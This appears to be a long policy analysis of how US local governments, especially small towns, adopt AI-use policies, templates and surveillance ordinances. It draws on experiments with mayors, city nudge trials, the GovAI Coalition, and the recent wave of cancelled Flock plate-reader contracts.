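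### What happens when someone hands officials the evidence?

Governments may act alike for separate reasons, a problem that an experiment can avoid. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment run with Brazil's National Confederation of Municipalities, which holds a convention every four years for newly elected and re-elected mayors. The sample was the 1,818 mayors due to attend in 2016 from municipalities of 5,000 to 100,000 people. The researchers invited 881 of them, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session on raising local tax revenue.

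The policy was a letter reminding taxpayers to pay. An experienced local presenter explained what such letters look like, went through the results of several trials, took questions and handed out a short written summary. Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who did not know which mayors had been invited phoned the municipalities to ask whether they sent reminders. The interviewers reached someone in 81 percent of the municipalities.

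In the uninvited group, 31.7 percent sent reminders. Attending the session raised the chance by 10.3 percentage points, with a standard error of 5.3. But only 37.9 percent of the invited mayors went, even though they were already at the convention. The effect of the invitations is the product of the two figures:

100 invitations × 0.379 × 0.103 = 3.9 additional adoptions

Of every 100 municipalities whose mayors received an invitation, about 32 would have sent reminders anyway, 4 sent them because of the session, and 64 sent none. Given the standard error, the 4 could be anything from zero to about 8. Only 45 percent of municipalities in that size range attended the convention, so inviting every mayor there would have added fewer than two adoptions per 100 municipalities if the rest of the country had heard nothing about the session.

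Indifference to evidence does not seem to explain the low yield. In a separate experiment, Hjort and colleagues offered 764 municipal officials the results of studies on early childhood programmes. The officials were willing to give up lottery tickets worth about $36 on average to see a result, and about three quarters changed their estimates after reading it. They gave more weight to large studies than to small ones. In the tax experiment, both the mayors and their finance staff came to hold more accurate beliefs about reminder letters, so some of the information spread within the town hall.

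A comparable session on AI might teach town officials how to write a rule for staff. Writing the rule is about as cheap as sending a reminder letter, and the presenter could hand out a template policy. But reminder letters bring in money, and the presenter in Brazil could quote a 12 percent gain in tax compliance, while no such figure exists for an AI policy. The missing figure may matter less than it seems, because Hjort and colleagues could not rule out that a plain recommendation would have worked as well. Even so, four adoptions per 100 invitations seems optimistic for a written rule, and more so for vendor checks or monitoring, which take far more work.

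Officials' ideology also affects which policies they are willing to learn about. Butler, Volden and colleagues (2017), in *Ideology, Learning, and Policy Diffusion*, ran two experiments within national surveys of US municipal officials. They described other cities' policies on zoning and home foreclosures and offered the officials a chance to learn more. Officials ideologically inclined against a policy were relatively unwilling to learn more about it. Stressing that the policy had succeeded, or that members of the official's own party had adopted it elsewhere, could overcome this reluctance.

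Rules for office chatbots aren't yet clearly associated with either party, so ideology may do little to slow their spread at first. If the rules become partisan, advocates will find it hard to point to proven success and would have to show officials that like-minded towns have adopted them. Towns with similar politics may then influence a town more than nearby ones do.

### Keeping a practice going

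A council that adopts a practice may still let it lapse. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) examines 30 US cities that ran 73 randomised trials between 2015 and 2019 with the North American office of the Behavioural Insights Team, which helps governments test small changes to letters, emails and other messages. In one trial, the city simplified a letter about unpaid traffic fines to see whether more people would pay. The changes should have been unusually easy for the cities to keep using, because they were cheap, the cities' own staff had helped to design them, and lawyers and managers had already approved them.

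Starting in 2021, DellaVigna and colleagues asked every department whether it had used the new version after its trial ended. Departments had done so in 20 of the 73 cases (27 percent). The counts below for different strengths of evidence come from the April 2024 research brief of the same title by DellaVigna, Kim and colleagues.

| Kind of trial | Number the city kept using | Share |
|---|---|---|
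| New version had no effect or a negative one | 4 of 16 | 25% |
| Positive effect, not statistically significant | 6 of 24 | 25% |
| Positive and statistically significant effect | 10 of 33 | 30% |
| Message was new to the city | 6 of 52 | 12% |
| Message changed one the city already sent | 14 of 21 | 67% |

Cities were much more likely to adopt a change when it built on a message they already sent, but strong evidence for the change made hardly any difference. DellaVigna and colleagues asked 118 researchers, nudge-unit staff and others to predict the results, and they expected a gap of 11 percentage points between new and existing messages. The actual gap was 55. It was no smaller for emails and texts, which cost almost nothing to send, so printing and postage don't explain it. It also appeared between trials in the same city, so it can't simply reflect some cities being better run than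 others.

They conclude that the main cause is organisational inertia. If a department already sends a fine notice every month, somebody has that job, and changing the wording is easy. If the message was created for a trial, nobody has the job of sending it once the trial ends. Whenever a city dropped a new message, it sent nothing in its place. Evidence did seem to matter when a city was already sending the message. Cities kept about 90 percent of the changes to existing messages that had a significant positive effect and 45 percent of the others, but there were only 21 such trials, so each share rests on about ten cases.

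Whether a trial tested a new or an existing message was not random, so some hidden difference between the two groups of trials could explain part of the gap. Controlling for policy area, staff seniority and several other features did not shrink it. DellaVigna and colleagues also reanalyzed the Brazilian data and found signs that, where municipalities were already sending letters, the session had persuaded more of them to improve those letters. That estimate was imprecise, and another model fitted the data about as well.

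Similarly, when city officials were asked about seven kinds of support for keeping a successful change, they put having decision-makers make it a priority first, and reminders and stronger evidence last. One respondent explained that evaluation becomes a lower priority for an employee "if it's not part of what their manager expects them to do".

The trials defined "adoption" as continued use, so the results are closer to evidence about implementation than about passing a rule. They suggest that AI oversight will last longest where it changes a job the office already does. A paragraph on chatbots could go into the computer-use policy that new employees sign. The clerk-treasurer could add two questions about AI to any form she already fills in when a software contract comes up for renewal. If she already reads every letter before signing it, human review only requires her to read more closely.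 A quarterly list of AI tools and a log of incidents would be new jobs in most small offices, so they are the most likely to lapse after a few months. The rates of 67 and 12 percent come from letters and emails and shouldn't be taken as forecasts for AI oversight.

Inertia also favours the AI tools over the checks on them. For instance, the feature that flags unusual meter readings is part of the billing software that the clerk opens every day. No one has to decide to keep it, but someone must remember the new task of checking its flags against the meters.

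### Places too small for these studies

None of these studies covered the smallest American governments. Shipan and Volden left out cities under 50,000, which make up about 96 percent of today's cities and towns, because data on them were scarcer and possibly less reliable. The Brazilian experiment included much smaller places, but its average municipality had about 21,000 residents, and its minimum of 5,000 would exclude three-quarters of American cities and towns. It also covered only mayors who planned to attend a national convention. The 73 trials took place in cities that had a research partner and enough staff to run experiments. Even among those cities, the smaller half kept 22 percent of the changes and the larger half 32 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

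The effects in a one-clerk town could be weaker or stronger. The clerk has less time to read about other places and probably no convention to attend. But she has hardly anyone to persuade, and could make a new check part of her week without a meeting. The practice would then depend entirely on her staying. In the 73 trials, cities kept 33 percent of the changes when someone who had worked on the trial was still in the department and 19 percent when everyone involved had left. That difference fell just short of statistical significance, but those departments had other employees who could have taken over, and a one-clerk town would not.

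## Do templates and professional networks reach small places?

Several organisations now offer free templates to a clerk-treasurer who wants an AI policy for her town. By the rough estimates used earlier, a template saves her about 16 hours. If each of the 14,624 cities and towns with under 5,000 residents saved as much, the total would be about 234,000 hours, or a year's work for more than 110 full-time employees. But the clerk has to hear about the templates, and a policy that works in a big city may be no use in an office with one employee.

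### A coalition that big cities built

One of the main sources of templates is the GovAI Coalition, a network of public agencies that the city of San José, California, set up in November 2023. According to the coalition's *Government AI Coalition*, it grew out of a purchasing problem in which companies were reluctant to tell San José's staff how their products handled privacy and data. Staff at other agencies had the same complaint, and about 50 agencies came to the first meeting. The coalition published its first templates on March 13, 2024, for any organisation to use.

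People wanted a text to copy before the coalition existed. In *Cities Co-Creating the Future of AI* (2024), an article from the Bay Area urban policy group SPUR, San José's privacy officer Albert Gehami recalled that people across the country had asked to use the city's guidelines. The guidelines required employees to check facts and to tell the public when AI had generated something.

The coalition's board consists of San José, five other cities (Bellevue, Long Beach, San Antonio, San Diego and St. Paul), Colorado's Department of Revenue and the transit agency for the Portland area. None of them is a small deployer. A starter guide from the GovAI Coalition matches each document to a kind of employee:

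| Document | Intended user | Work left for the town |
|---|---|---|
| AI Policy | Leadership | Choose which uses to prohibit, check that no department already has them, get the policy approved |
| AI Governance Handbook | An "AI expert" on the staff | Assign roles, review each tool, assess its effects on people, manage requests for proposals |
| AI FactSheet, a kind of nutrition label for an AI system | Purchasing and legal staff | Get the vendor to fill it in, then judge the answers |
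| Vendor Agreement, a legal addendum for AI systems | Purchasing and legal staff | Get the vendor to sign it |
| AI Incident Response Plan | Cybersecurity staff | Decide who responds to a failure and make sure they know how |

The GovAI Coalition has advertised these documents as "plug-and-play". That is roughly true of the policy, but the handbook mostly describes ongoing work. Under the City of San José's *San Jose AI Policy 1.7.12*, the privacy officer or a designee coordinates a review of each AI system, and the Finance Department or another purchasing department obtains the technical documentation from the vendor.

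A presentation by the GovAI Coalition (2025) advises new members to find people who work in cybersecurity, law, purchasing and technology leadership, plus a volunteer to become the AI expert. It makes some allowance for smaller offices by letting one employee fill several roles and the volunteer learn on the job. In the Indiana town, the clerk-treasurer would fill all five roles. An earlier coalition guide also recommended a working group with regular meetings where employees could ask questions, and she would be its only member. Combining the roles makes her responsible for the paperwork but leaves nobody to check her decisions.

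### Is it still growing?

The coalition had over 300 local governments by the fall of 2024, according to SPUR, and over 850 public agencies by August 2025, according to its own presentation. *San Jose moves GovAI coalition into non-profit model* (Andrews, 2026) put the number at over 900 in April 2026. The table below lists each figure as exact, dates the second to October 2024, and compares the totals with the Census Bureau's count of 91,438 local governments.

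| Date | Agencies | New agencies per month since the previous figure | Equivalent share of US local governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | About 50 | – | 0.05% |
| Fall 2024 | Over 300 | 23 | 0.3% |
| August 2025 | Over 850 | 55 | 0.9% |
| April 2026 | Over 900 | 6 | 1.0% |

The true share is below 1 percent, because some members are state and federal agencies. Special districts make up a large part of the total, and many have little use for a city's AI policy. Without them, the share would be at most about 1.8 percent.

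Growth in the number of member agencies has almost certainly slowed. Even if "over 850" meant exactly 850 and "over 900" meant 999, the coalition would have gained only 19 agencies a month after August 2025, about a third of the earlier rate. The earlier rate may be a little too high, since the 2024 figure counts local governments and the later ones count all public agencies. Between the last two dates, individual membership rose about 20 percent, from over 2,500 people to over 3,000, while the number of agencies rose about 6 percent. Much of the recent growth in individual membership therefore probably came from employees of agencies that already belonged.

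The coalition would need more than 12 years to reach a tenth of American local governments at 55 new agencies a month, and over a century at six a month. It may be running out of governments whose staff have time to attend its meetings, since only 810 American cities have 50,000 or more residents.

In April 2026 San José's council voted unanimously to turn the coalition into an independent non-profit. Khaled Tawfik, the city's chief information officer, said the change would give it access to philanthropic funding. Jonathan Behnke, San Diego's chief information officer and a coalition board member, said in StateScoop's *San Jose, California, city leaders vote to make AI coalition an independent non-profit* that the volunteers who run it have limited time and that paid staff could do more for members. Paid staff might, for instance, help a town simplify a template, which would be more useful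 to small places than a longer list of members.

### Joining is not adopting

A public agency joins the coalition by registering its support, and it can stay a member for years without adopting anything. The only available count of adopters comes from Gehami, who told SPUR in the fall of 2024 that more than 100 agencies had adopted the coalition's materials or were in the process of doing so. That was about a third of the local governments that belonged at the time. Some of these agencies may have no AI policy, since the materials also cover what to expect from vendors and an agency could have adopted only that part.

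Gehami did not split the number by size. SPUR names Nederland, Colorado, a town of about 1,500 people, as a member, but membership doesn't show that the town has a policy. The coalition's 2025 presentation reports over 100 shared purchasing contracts and over 50 use cases. It also mentions that members have created policies from the templates, but gives no figure.

It would probably take the coalition little effort to count the small places that use its templates. It asks members to upload their adopted policies to a shared repository, so one person could match each policy to the Census Bureau's population figures in a spreadsheet. The count would be a minimum, because some members won't have uploaded their policies and any town can use the templates without joining.

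### Channels closer to small towns

The Pennsylvania officials surveyed by Silva and colleagues preferred talking to peers in nearby places over reading guidance. National networks also offer conversation, but mostly with people in other kinds of jobs. The coalition runs committees and an annual summit in San José. The National League of Cities, which represents city governments to the federal government, runs a quarterly forum whose participants are mayors, council members and senior innovation and technology staff. *How NLC's AI & Emerging Tech Forum Is Advancing Responsible AI* (Jordan, 2026) reports that 9 percent of local governments have formal AI policies. This matches ICMA's 2024 result and may not be a new measurement.

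The National League of Cities also published a guide, *Creating AI Policy or Guidelines in Your City*, on October 2, 2026, but a town must be a dues-paying member to read it. Journalists and congressional staff can ask for free access.

State municipal leagues are in a better position because they write for cities that share one set of state laws. The League of Minnesota Cities (2026) updated its public advice on October 5, 2026, and offers a model AI policy as a downloadable, editable Word document. The advice divides city data into three levels of risk under Minnesota's data practices law. Low-risk data is information that the law defines as public and the city intends to make public. High-risk data includes health information, Social Security numbers and bank account numbers. Everything in between is moderate-risk. The league advises cities to put only low-risk data into AI services and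 warns that uploading anything else could count as a data breach.

A clerk can follow this rule without knowing how any AI product works, but she has to know which of her records are public. If she wants a chatbot to improve a letter about an overdue water bill, she leaves out the account details. The league also lets clerks draft council minutes with AI as long as they review and edit the result, which makes human review part of a job they already do.

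The league has also added AI to a document many offices already have. The League of Minnesota Cities' *The Minnesota Government Data Practices Act in the Age of AI* refers cities to a model computer-use policy that covers AI, along with sample wording. The *Technology Use Policy* of Huntington City, Utah, also covers AI in one section of a broader policy. City employees may use AI for routine, non-sensitive work such as letters, notices and summaries, and an employee must review and edit all output before the city uses it. If inertia works here as it did in the city letter trials, a section in an existing policy may last longer than a separate AI policy.

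Universities and regional bodies fill some of the gaps. The University of Michigan's Science, Technology, and Public Policy Program (2024) wrote a handbook for local governments that starts with the basics, such as the point that anyone who has used spell check has used AI. It also includes guidelines on generative AI and a checklist for assessing tools. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the program released it jointly with the Michigan Municipal League, which gave the handbook a way to reach local governments.

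In early 2024, the North Carolina regional council Centralina brought together municipal representatives from its nine counties to write the *Generative AI Policy Guidance Document for Local Governments*, which includes template language. Of these efforts, it comes closest to what the Pennsylvania officials wanted, because the officials who wrote it work near those who might use it. Towns too short of staff to send anyone probably had the least say in it.

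We don't know how many small places have adopted a template from a league or university. Posting a template for download does less to encourage adoption than the session for Brazilian mayors, which itself added few adoptions. State leagues are probably the best way to reach their small-town members, but this judgment is based on the leagues' membership and legal knowledge, not on measured results.

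### Centralia signs and Rapid City waits

Centralia, Missouri, had about 4,500 residents at the 2020 census. On September 21, 2026, its Board of Aldermen approved rules on how city staff may use generative AI. The board also approved a form that staff must sign, setting out when AI use is appropriate and when it isn't (Hayes, 2026, *Centralia puts guardrails on city staff using generative artificial intelligence*). Some public employees don't know whether their employer has a rule on AI, and requiring a signature makes sure they do.

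The board's reasons for acting are less clear. KBIA, the public radio station that carried *'An extra layer of protection'* (Berlin, 2026), tagged this story on the vote "staff shortages" as well as AI. Short-staffed towns in Maine turned to AI for help, and Centralia may have too, but a news tag is weak evidence of a board's motives. The origin of the wording is also uncertain. Within the same week, *Cole County developing guidelines for employee use of artificial intelligence* (Andre, 2026) described another mid-Missouri government drafting rules for its staff. One may have influenced the other, or both may have been reacting to the same news.

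*'It's not foolproof'* (Berlin, 2026) returned to Centralia's use of AI in November, two months after the vote. Its main picture was a flyer with AI-altered images that the city had posted to advertise a public meeting. The flyer shows that the city uses AI openly, but not whether the signed rules changed how staff make such materials.

Rapid City, South Dakota, is much larger, with about 75,000 residents in 2020 and an IT director. In October 2026 its council considered a policy for employees with six principles: human oversight, transparency, accountability, fairness, privacy protection and security. According to KOTA Radio's *Rapid City Council Delays Artificial Intelligence Policy for Further Review* (2026), a local AI consultant, Jordan Mason, objected that the draft did not define "AI tools", "sensitive data" or "appropriate review". The IT director, Jim Gilbert, replied that the draft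 was a general framework and that a detailed toolkit would follow. The council then voted unanimously to have staff write a fuller policy, and the city has given no date for it.

Mason had a point, because "appropriate review" can only mean that the clerk reads the text in a one-clerk office, but could come to mean something different in each department of a larger city. While a city waits, though, its staff can go on using AI without the policy. Everett, Washington, avoided this by issuing provisional guidelines in June 2024. It is now working on a stronger version based on the GovAI Coalition's model, according to The Daily Herald's *Keep a mindful eye on government use of AI chatbots*. Rapid City could also have adopted its six principles provisionally and improved them later.

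KOTA Radio doesn't mention where Rapid City's draft came from, and the principles are too common to identify a source. Nearly all of them also appear in the Benton Institute's *AI in Local Government*, which summarises an analysis of public documents from 21 cities and counties.

Both cases also suggest that a template saves less time in council debate than in drafting. In Centerville, Utah, the city manager brought a staff AI policy to the council in October 2025. The members agreed that the city needed a framework but spent close to an hour discussing it and disagreed about how strict it should be (Petersen, 2025, *City council grapples with AI policy*). A template doesn't settle that kind of disagreement. A larger city can have its staff write another draft, but small-town staff have to fit the rewriting around work such as payroll and may never finish it.

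### The case for copying, and against it

The analysis of 21 cities and counties found that their policies tend to draw on federal, state and other local guidance, so borrowing is normal among places that have published policies. But the analysis can't show whether borrowing made them more likely to act, because it would leave out any town that downloaded a template and then gave up.

Two small cities modelled their AI policies on those of much larger governments, which fits the pattern of imitation in the smoking studies. Cortez, Colorado, with about 8,800 residents in 2020, built an eight-page policy from those of Boulder County, San José, Boston, Seattle and Washington state, according to The Journal's *City of Cortez adopts AI policy*. Eureka, California, a city of about 26,500, largely modelled its policy on Sonoma County's, with additions by its own staff, its finance director said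 in Government Technology's *Eureka Revises AI Policy After Debate on Privacy, Jobs and Ethics*.

Small cities also look to each other. On April 20, 2026, North Pole, Alaska, which has around 2,200 residents, adopted an AI policy. Seventeen days later, the mayor of Homer, another small Alaskan city, attached that policy to *Memorandum CC-26-097* (Lord, 2026), which proposed AI rules for Homer's council and advisory bodies. The mayor had worked out Homer's own wording with the city manager, clerk and IT director, and mainly took from North Pole a warning that prompts and chat transcripts may be public records. Such a warning is easy to share between cities in the same state, and the mayor could pass it on without copying any of the policy's text.

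*Developing and Updating AI Use Policies* (2026), a post on Coates' Canons, the University of North Carolina School of Government's blog for local officials, first recommends that governments not simply copy and paste an existing policy. Policies from around the country often share very similar terms, some of them "impractical, illogical, or unnecessary", and a government's needs depend on its state's law and its own size, staff, money and tolerance for risk. When the post's author instead asked ChatGPT for an AI policy for a North Carolina local government, the draft had 28 sections, many of them redundant, and included unprompted rules on which uses to allow and which to ban.

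Some common policy terms cause problems even in well-staffed cities. A policy may sort AI uses into low, medium and high risk without specifying whether employees may go ahead with a high-risk one. Another may require a label on anything written with AI, leaving employees to guess whether that includes an internal email or a report that began as a chatbot's outline and was rewritten ten times. Homer dealt with the labeling problem by asking for disclosure only when someone uses substantial AI text with little change.

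North Pole's policy is careful and only five pages long, but it would not suit the Indiana town. It lets employees use generative AI for city business only through tools that the city's information technology consultant has approved. If the Indiana town has no such consultant, copying the policy unchanged would ban all AI use for town business, and the clerk-treasurer would break it the next time she used her free chatbot for work. If a resident requested AI records, the policy would require her to retrieve her prompts and give them to the city clerk, who decides what to withhold, but she would be filling both roles. The legal footnotes would cite Alaskan statutes rather than Indiana ones. The result would be paper compliance, with a thorough policy on file and no change in how the town uses AI.

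North Pole wrote for a city that has a consultant, so it isn't to blame for this. Huntington City's rules for routine, non-sensitive tasks would suit the Indiana town far better. Copying causes problems mostly when a town chooses a policy written for a larger government and leaves that government's job titles in. According to RANGE Media, IT departments lead most of the work on state and local AI policies, so many of the policies in circulation probably assume that the government using them has an IT department.

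The North Carolina advice also recommends involving a lawyer and IT leaders, making an inventory of AI uses first, and reviewing the policy at least once a year. A county could do all of this, but a town clerk who tried to follow every recommendation before adopting anything might well never adopt a policy. In the meantime, she or a colleague could paste residents' records into a chatbot. For a town with no rule at all, copying a page from a similar town in the same state is probably better than waiting for a tailored policy. Before the council votes, somebody should check that every job title in the text belongs to a real person and that the references to state law are right.

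### Which rungs a template can supply

Most of the ladder of practices has some paperwork in it, and a template can supply that part:

| Practice | What a template can supply | What the town still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Written rule | Nearly all the wording | Choices about tools and data, a named contact, a check against state law |
| List of tools in use | Questions to put to employees | Someone to ask them, and to ask again later |
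| Vendor check | A fact sheet and contract terms | A vendor willing to answer, and someone able to judge the answers |
| Human review of outputs | A sentence requiring it | Time, knowledge of the subject, and the standing to overrule the tool |
| Monitoring and incident reporting | A log form and a response plan | Someone to notice failures and someone to receive the reports |
| Ability to stop a system | A contract clause on leaving | A vendor that accepts it, and a manual fallback that works |

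The written rule is the only practice that a template can nearly complete. The inventory questions in the North Carolina advice, such as whether employees use personal accounts for work, would give a clerk a good start on the list. The coalition's own history suggests that templates will help less with vendor checks. San José, one of the largest cities in the country, had trouble getting companies to explain how they handled data and needed support from other agencies to press them. A town of 1,200 can send the same fact sheet to its billing company, but the company is much less likely to return it.

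A policy can also depend on something that doesn't exist yet. Eureka's policy requires AI training for staff, but the requirement was broad when the council approved it because the city's risk pool was still developing the courses.

Templates help least with human review. A template saves the clerk some of the one-time work of writing a policy, but she still has to read the AI's output every week.

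## Do model ordinances spread, and what makes councils act sooner?

A manager can often adopt a template policy without a vote, but a model ordinance needs a council to pass a law that binds its own departments, and residents may be able to go to court over it. The best-documented example is a police surveillance ordinance that the Northern California branch of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) drafted in 2014. The national ACLU has promoted the idea since 2016 under the name Community Control Over Police Surveillance. The draft predates today's AI, but it covers products that now rely on AI, such as license plate readers and face matching. It also contains some version of every practice on the ladder except human review of outputs.

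### From grant application to annual report

The ACLU of Northern California's *Model Surveillance & Community Safety Ordinance* requires a police chief who wants cameras that read licence plates to get the council's approval at a public hearing before applying for a grant to pay for them. Free cameras need approval too. The department must give the council two documents at least 45 days before the hearing, and the council must publish both at least 30 days before it.

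The impact report explains how the cameras work, what they are for, where they will go, how much crime those places have, what they will cost and how they might affect civil liberties. The use policy is legally binding and has ten required parts, including who may search the data and for what purpose, how long the department keeps it, which outside agencies can see it, and who checks for misuse. The council may approve the cameras only if it finds that the benefits outweigh the costs and that the proposal will safeguard civil liberties.

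The department then reports every year on how it used the cameras, who received the data, what residents complained about, what any audits found, whether the cameras seem to work and what they cost. If the council decides the cameras are no longer worth it, it has to stop their use or change the policy. A department that already owns surveillance equipment has 90 days to submit a policy for it. If the council hasn't approved that policy 60 days later, the department must switch the equipment off.

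Any person may sue to enforce the ordinance, and a court must award legal fees to a plaintiff who wins. An official who wilfully or recklessly breaks it commits a misdemeanour, punishable by a fine of up to $1,000, up to six months in jail, or both.

This is a lot of paperwork for a small department. One with four officers, plate readers, body cameras and a drone would need three use policies in the first three months and three reports every year. The chief would probably write all of them, including the section on who audits the chief's own searches. At 15 hours per policy and 8 per report (rough estimates again), the work would take 45 hours at the start and 24 hours a year, not counting the council's time.

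The definition of surveillance technology is also very wide, covering any electronic system used to collect or process information that could be associated with a person. Read literally, it includes the Indiana town's water billing software, so the clerk-treasurer would have to give the council an annual surveillance report on it. A small town would need a lawyer to narrow the definition before passing the ordinance.

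### Fourteen places by 2020

Fidler (2020) identified 14 local governments with rules of this kind in *Fourteen Places Have Passed Local Surveillance Laws. Here's How They're Doing*. Santa Clara County, California, acted in 2016, Seattle and Nashville in 2017, seven more places in 2018, San Francisco in 2019, and Madison and New York City in 2020. The fourteenth, Somerville, Massachusetts, has a mayoral executive order instead of an ordinance.

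Cities including Boston, Detroit and San Diego have since passed similar laws. But even if the total has doubled to 28, that is fewer than one in a thousand of the country's 38,704 municipalities, counties and townships.

Six of the 14 are in California and three are in Massachusetts. All 14 lean Democratic in national elections. Yellow Springs, Ohio, a college village of about 3,700 people, is the only one with fewer than 50,000 residents.

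Public anger seems to have helped. Fidler associates the laws' momentum with the Ferguson protests of 2014 and the Standing Rock pipeline protests of 2016, and New York and Madison adopted theirs during the 2020 protests against police brutality. Even with three waves of protest, there were only about two adopters a year.

Fidler also looked for evidence that the laws were in use. Seven places were active, four were inactive, Madison and New York had acted too recently to judge, and public documents were inconclusive for Nashville. Santa Clara County, Oakland and Davis had gone furthest, with approvals, revised policies and annual reports. Cambridge, Berkeley and San Francisco had so far produced only reports, although Cambridge and Berkeley had begun reviewing purchases and policies.

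The inactive places were Somerville, Lawrence, Palo Alto and Yellow Springs, which tend to be smaller than the active ones. Fidler suggests that they may have had little surveillance for the laws to govern. That can't be the whole explanation if their police owned any equipment the laws cover, because all 14 laws require annual reports on its use. Only one adopter was very small, so the record is weak evidence about small towns in general, but that adopter showed no activity about two years after passing its law.

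Several places weakened the model. New York's council can require police to report their surveillance tools but can't reject them. Eight of the 14 laws give residents some right to sue, though few go as far as the ACLU's text. The right to sue was often among the most contested provisions, according to council minutes. Using it depends on someone noticing the violation and finding a lawyer who will wait to be paid until the case is won, which is harder in a village than in Oakland.

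Fidler was most disappointed by the laws' treatment of vendors. Some companies make police sign nondisclosure agreements, which can hide a tool from courts and the public. Fewer than half of the laws deal with these agreements. Seattle and Berkeley require the police to publish them, and only Oakland, Lawrence and Yellow Springs ban them. Two of the three places with this strictest rule were also on the inactive list, so the quality of an ordinance is a poor guide to whether anyone carries it out.

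### The cameras spread much faster

Flock Safety, an Atlanta company, makes one of the products such an ordinance would govern. It has sold plate readers to homeowners' associations and neighbourhood watch groups since 2017 (Wilkins, 2026, *Flock Safety Hits Staff With Massive Layoffs*). The cameras also record a vehicle's make, model and colour, and police can search all of this across a national network (Michigan Public, 2026). A department in one state can therefore follow a car through towns it has never dealt with.

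Flock says it has cameras in more than 5,000 communities, is linked to over 4,800 police agencies in 49 states, and reads more than 20 billion license plates a month, according to Blaze Media. The 4,800 agencies would be about 27 percent of the agencies in the 2018 police census. Some agencies may only search other agencies' cameras, and "communities" may include housing developments as well as towns.

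| | Surveillance ordinance | Flock cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2014 | 2017 |
| Adopters | 14 by September 2020 | More than 5,000 communities by August 2026 |
| Average per year | About 2 | About 550 |
| What the department must do first | Write a report and a policy, then wait for a hearing | Sign a contract or accept a trial |
| Who promotes it | ACLU branches and local volunteers | A company with about 1,600 employees before October 2026 |

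Even if half of the communities turned out to be housing developments, the cameras would have spread more than a hundred times as fast.

Staff and money explain part of the difference. Primack (2026), in *Flock is laying off 28% of its staff*, puts Flock's staff at 1,600 and reports that investors valued the company at $8.4 billion in April 2026. A salesperson who signs up one police chief earns money for the company and so has good reason to call the next one. Volunteers who win a council vote have given up their evenings to do it, and the next town needs its own volunteers.

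The purchase also requires very little work from a department. Fidler notes that police buying is usually handled internally and seldom debated in public. Flock has offered trials, so a sheriff could put up cameras before deciding whether to pay for them. Federal programmes give surveillance equipment to local police, usually without any local political decision, and some Texas cities paid for their plate readers with state funds. The ordinance, by contrast, provides no money for the person who has to write the reports.

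The product also becomes more useful as it spreads, because each new customer adds cameras that existing customers can search. An ordinance in the next town gives a council a text to copy, but it doesn't make the council's own ordinance work better.

### How many places have left?

Flock's customers then began leaving. TechSpot's *Cities are dropping Flock's surveillance cameras at a record pace* (2026) reports that 214 cities and counties had dropped the company since 2021, according to a count by Secure Justice, a privacy group in Oakland. Ninety of those cities and counties did so in August 2026.

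The longest list so far comes from the Institute for Justice (2026), a nonprofit law firm that is suing San José and Norfolk, Virginia, over plate readers. It has 284 entries for the period from the start of 2025 to October 22, 2026. Newport, Kentucky, and the city of Newburgh, New York, each appear twice, so the number of local governments is 282. Sorting the entries by date shows how sudden the wave was:

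| Period | Entries |
|---|---|
| 2025 | 21 |
| January–June 2026 | 36 |
| July 2026 | 22 |
| August 2026 | 86 |
| September 2026 | 89 |
| October 1–22, 2026 | 30 |

At October's rate, a full month would have about 42 exits, half of September's number. Some October decisions had probably not reached the list yet, so the real slowdown may be smaller.

There is no later total. WSB-TV's *Flock lays off 391 employees* (2026) still gave the Institute's figure as more than 280 on December 2, but exits have continued. San Diego's council voted unanimously in November to shut off its cameras, according to *San Diego Ends Flock Contract* (2026), from the campaign site DeFlock The USA. Wilkins reports that voters rejected Flock's plate readers in many local referendums.

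Other groups have published much lower totals, mostly because they stopped counting earlier. Common Dreams cites a total from a project called Ban Flock Cameras. *LAPD Drops Flock Safety Contract as Backlash Against AI Surveillance Grows Nationwide* (Curl, 2026) reports the ACLU's figure, and OPB's *Amid intense backlash, people are vandalizing Flock surveillance cameras* (2026) includes one from the campaign group DeFlock.

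| Who counted | What counts as an exit | Period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACLU | Localities that ended Flock contracts | Year to July 2026 | More than 55 |
| Ban Flock Cameras | Flock contracts terminated | August 2021–May 2026 | 82 |
| DeFlock | Cities that switched off cameras or cancelled, similar vendors included | To August 2026 | At least 100 |
| Secure Justice | Flock contracts ended, suspended or not renewed | 2021–late August 2026 | 214 |
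| Institute for Justice | Plate-reader contracts cancelled or not renewed, without pauses or changes of vendor | January 2025–October 22, 2026 | 282 |

Secure Justice's *Flock Termination Tracker* includes suspensions and institutions that aren't local governments. The Institute leaves out places that only paused. In early October the council of Lincoln Park, Michigan, had its cameras covered with black plastic bags while it considered what to do, as the photograph with Primack's article shows. Secure Justice would count that as an exit, but the Institute would not. In principle the Institute covers every plate-reader company, but its entries all name Flock except one, which names no company.

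An exit on either list doesn't always mean a place has switched its cameras off. Secure Justice generally dates an exit by the vote or announcement. The Institute includes Richmond, Virginia, whose contract runs until July 2027, and 14 places that cancelled before they started using the cameras.

Despite these differences, the two lists agree fairly well. For January to August 2026, the Institute has 144 entries and Secure Justice had 165. For August alone, the figures are 86 and 90. Adding the Institute's later entries to Secure Justice's 214 gives roughly 330 exits since 2021, but this total mixes two definitions.

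Flock responded in August that new city partnerships had outpaced non-renewals by about ten to one in 2026. The company did not say how many new customers it had, and its claim depends heavily on what it counted as a non-renewal. Of the Institute's 144 entries for those eight months, only 34 are non-renewals, and the rest are contracts cancelled early or before deployment. Ten to one would mean about 340 new cities if Flock counted only the non-renewals, and about 1,440 if it counted every exit. The first number seems more plausible for a company that had reached some 5,000 communities in nine years.

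By December the company had cut 391 jobs, about 28 percent of its staff, after growing more slowly than it had expected in 2026, according to ABC News' *Flock Safety cuts 28% of workforce, vows new safeguards* (2026). But it was still growing. The 282 exits equal about 6 percent of the communities Flock claims, so well over nine in ten have probably kept their cameras.

### What set off the wave

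Curl describes the early exits, up to July, as a reaction to federal immigration officials getting access to the data. Woodburn, Oregon, ended its contract after an audit found that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had access, and the village of Dutchtown, Missouri, left because of similar fears.

The Institute gives a one-sentence reason for most exits. ICE or federal access is mentioned in 5 of the 57 entries before July 2026, but in only 1 of the 227 from July on. Such short summaries must leave out a lot, but immigration clearly wasn't the main public reason in August and September, when most places left. Many of those places were in conservative areas, such as rural counties in Texas and Virginia, where cooperating with ICE would have been less controversial. Their sheriffs and councils cited privacy, the Fourth Amendment (which limits government searches) and residents' trust.

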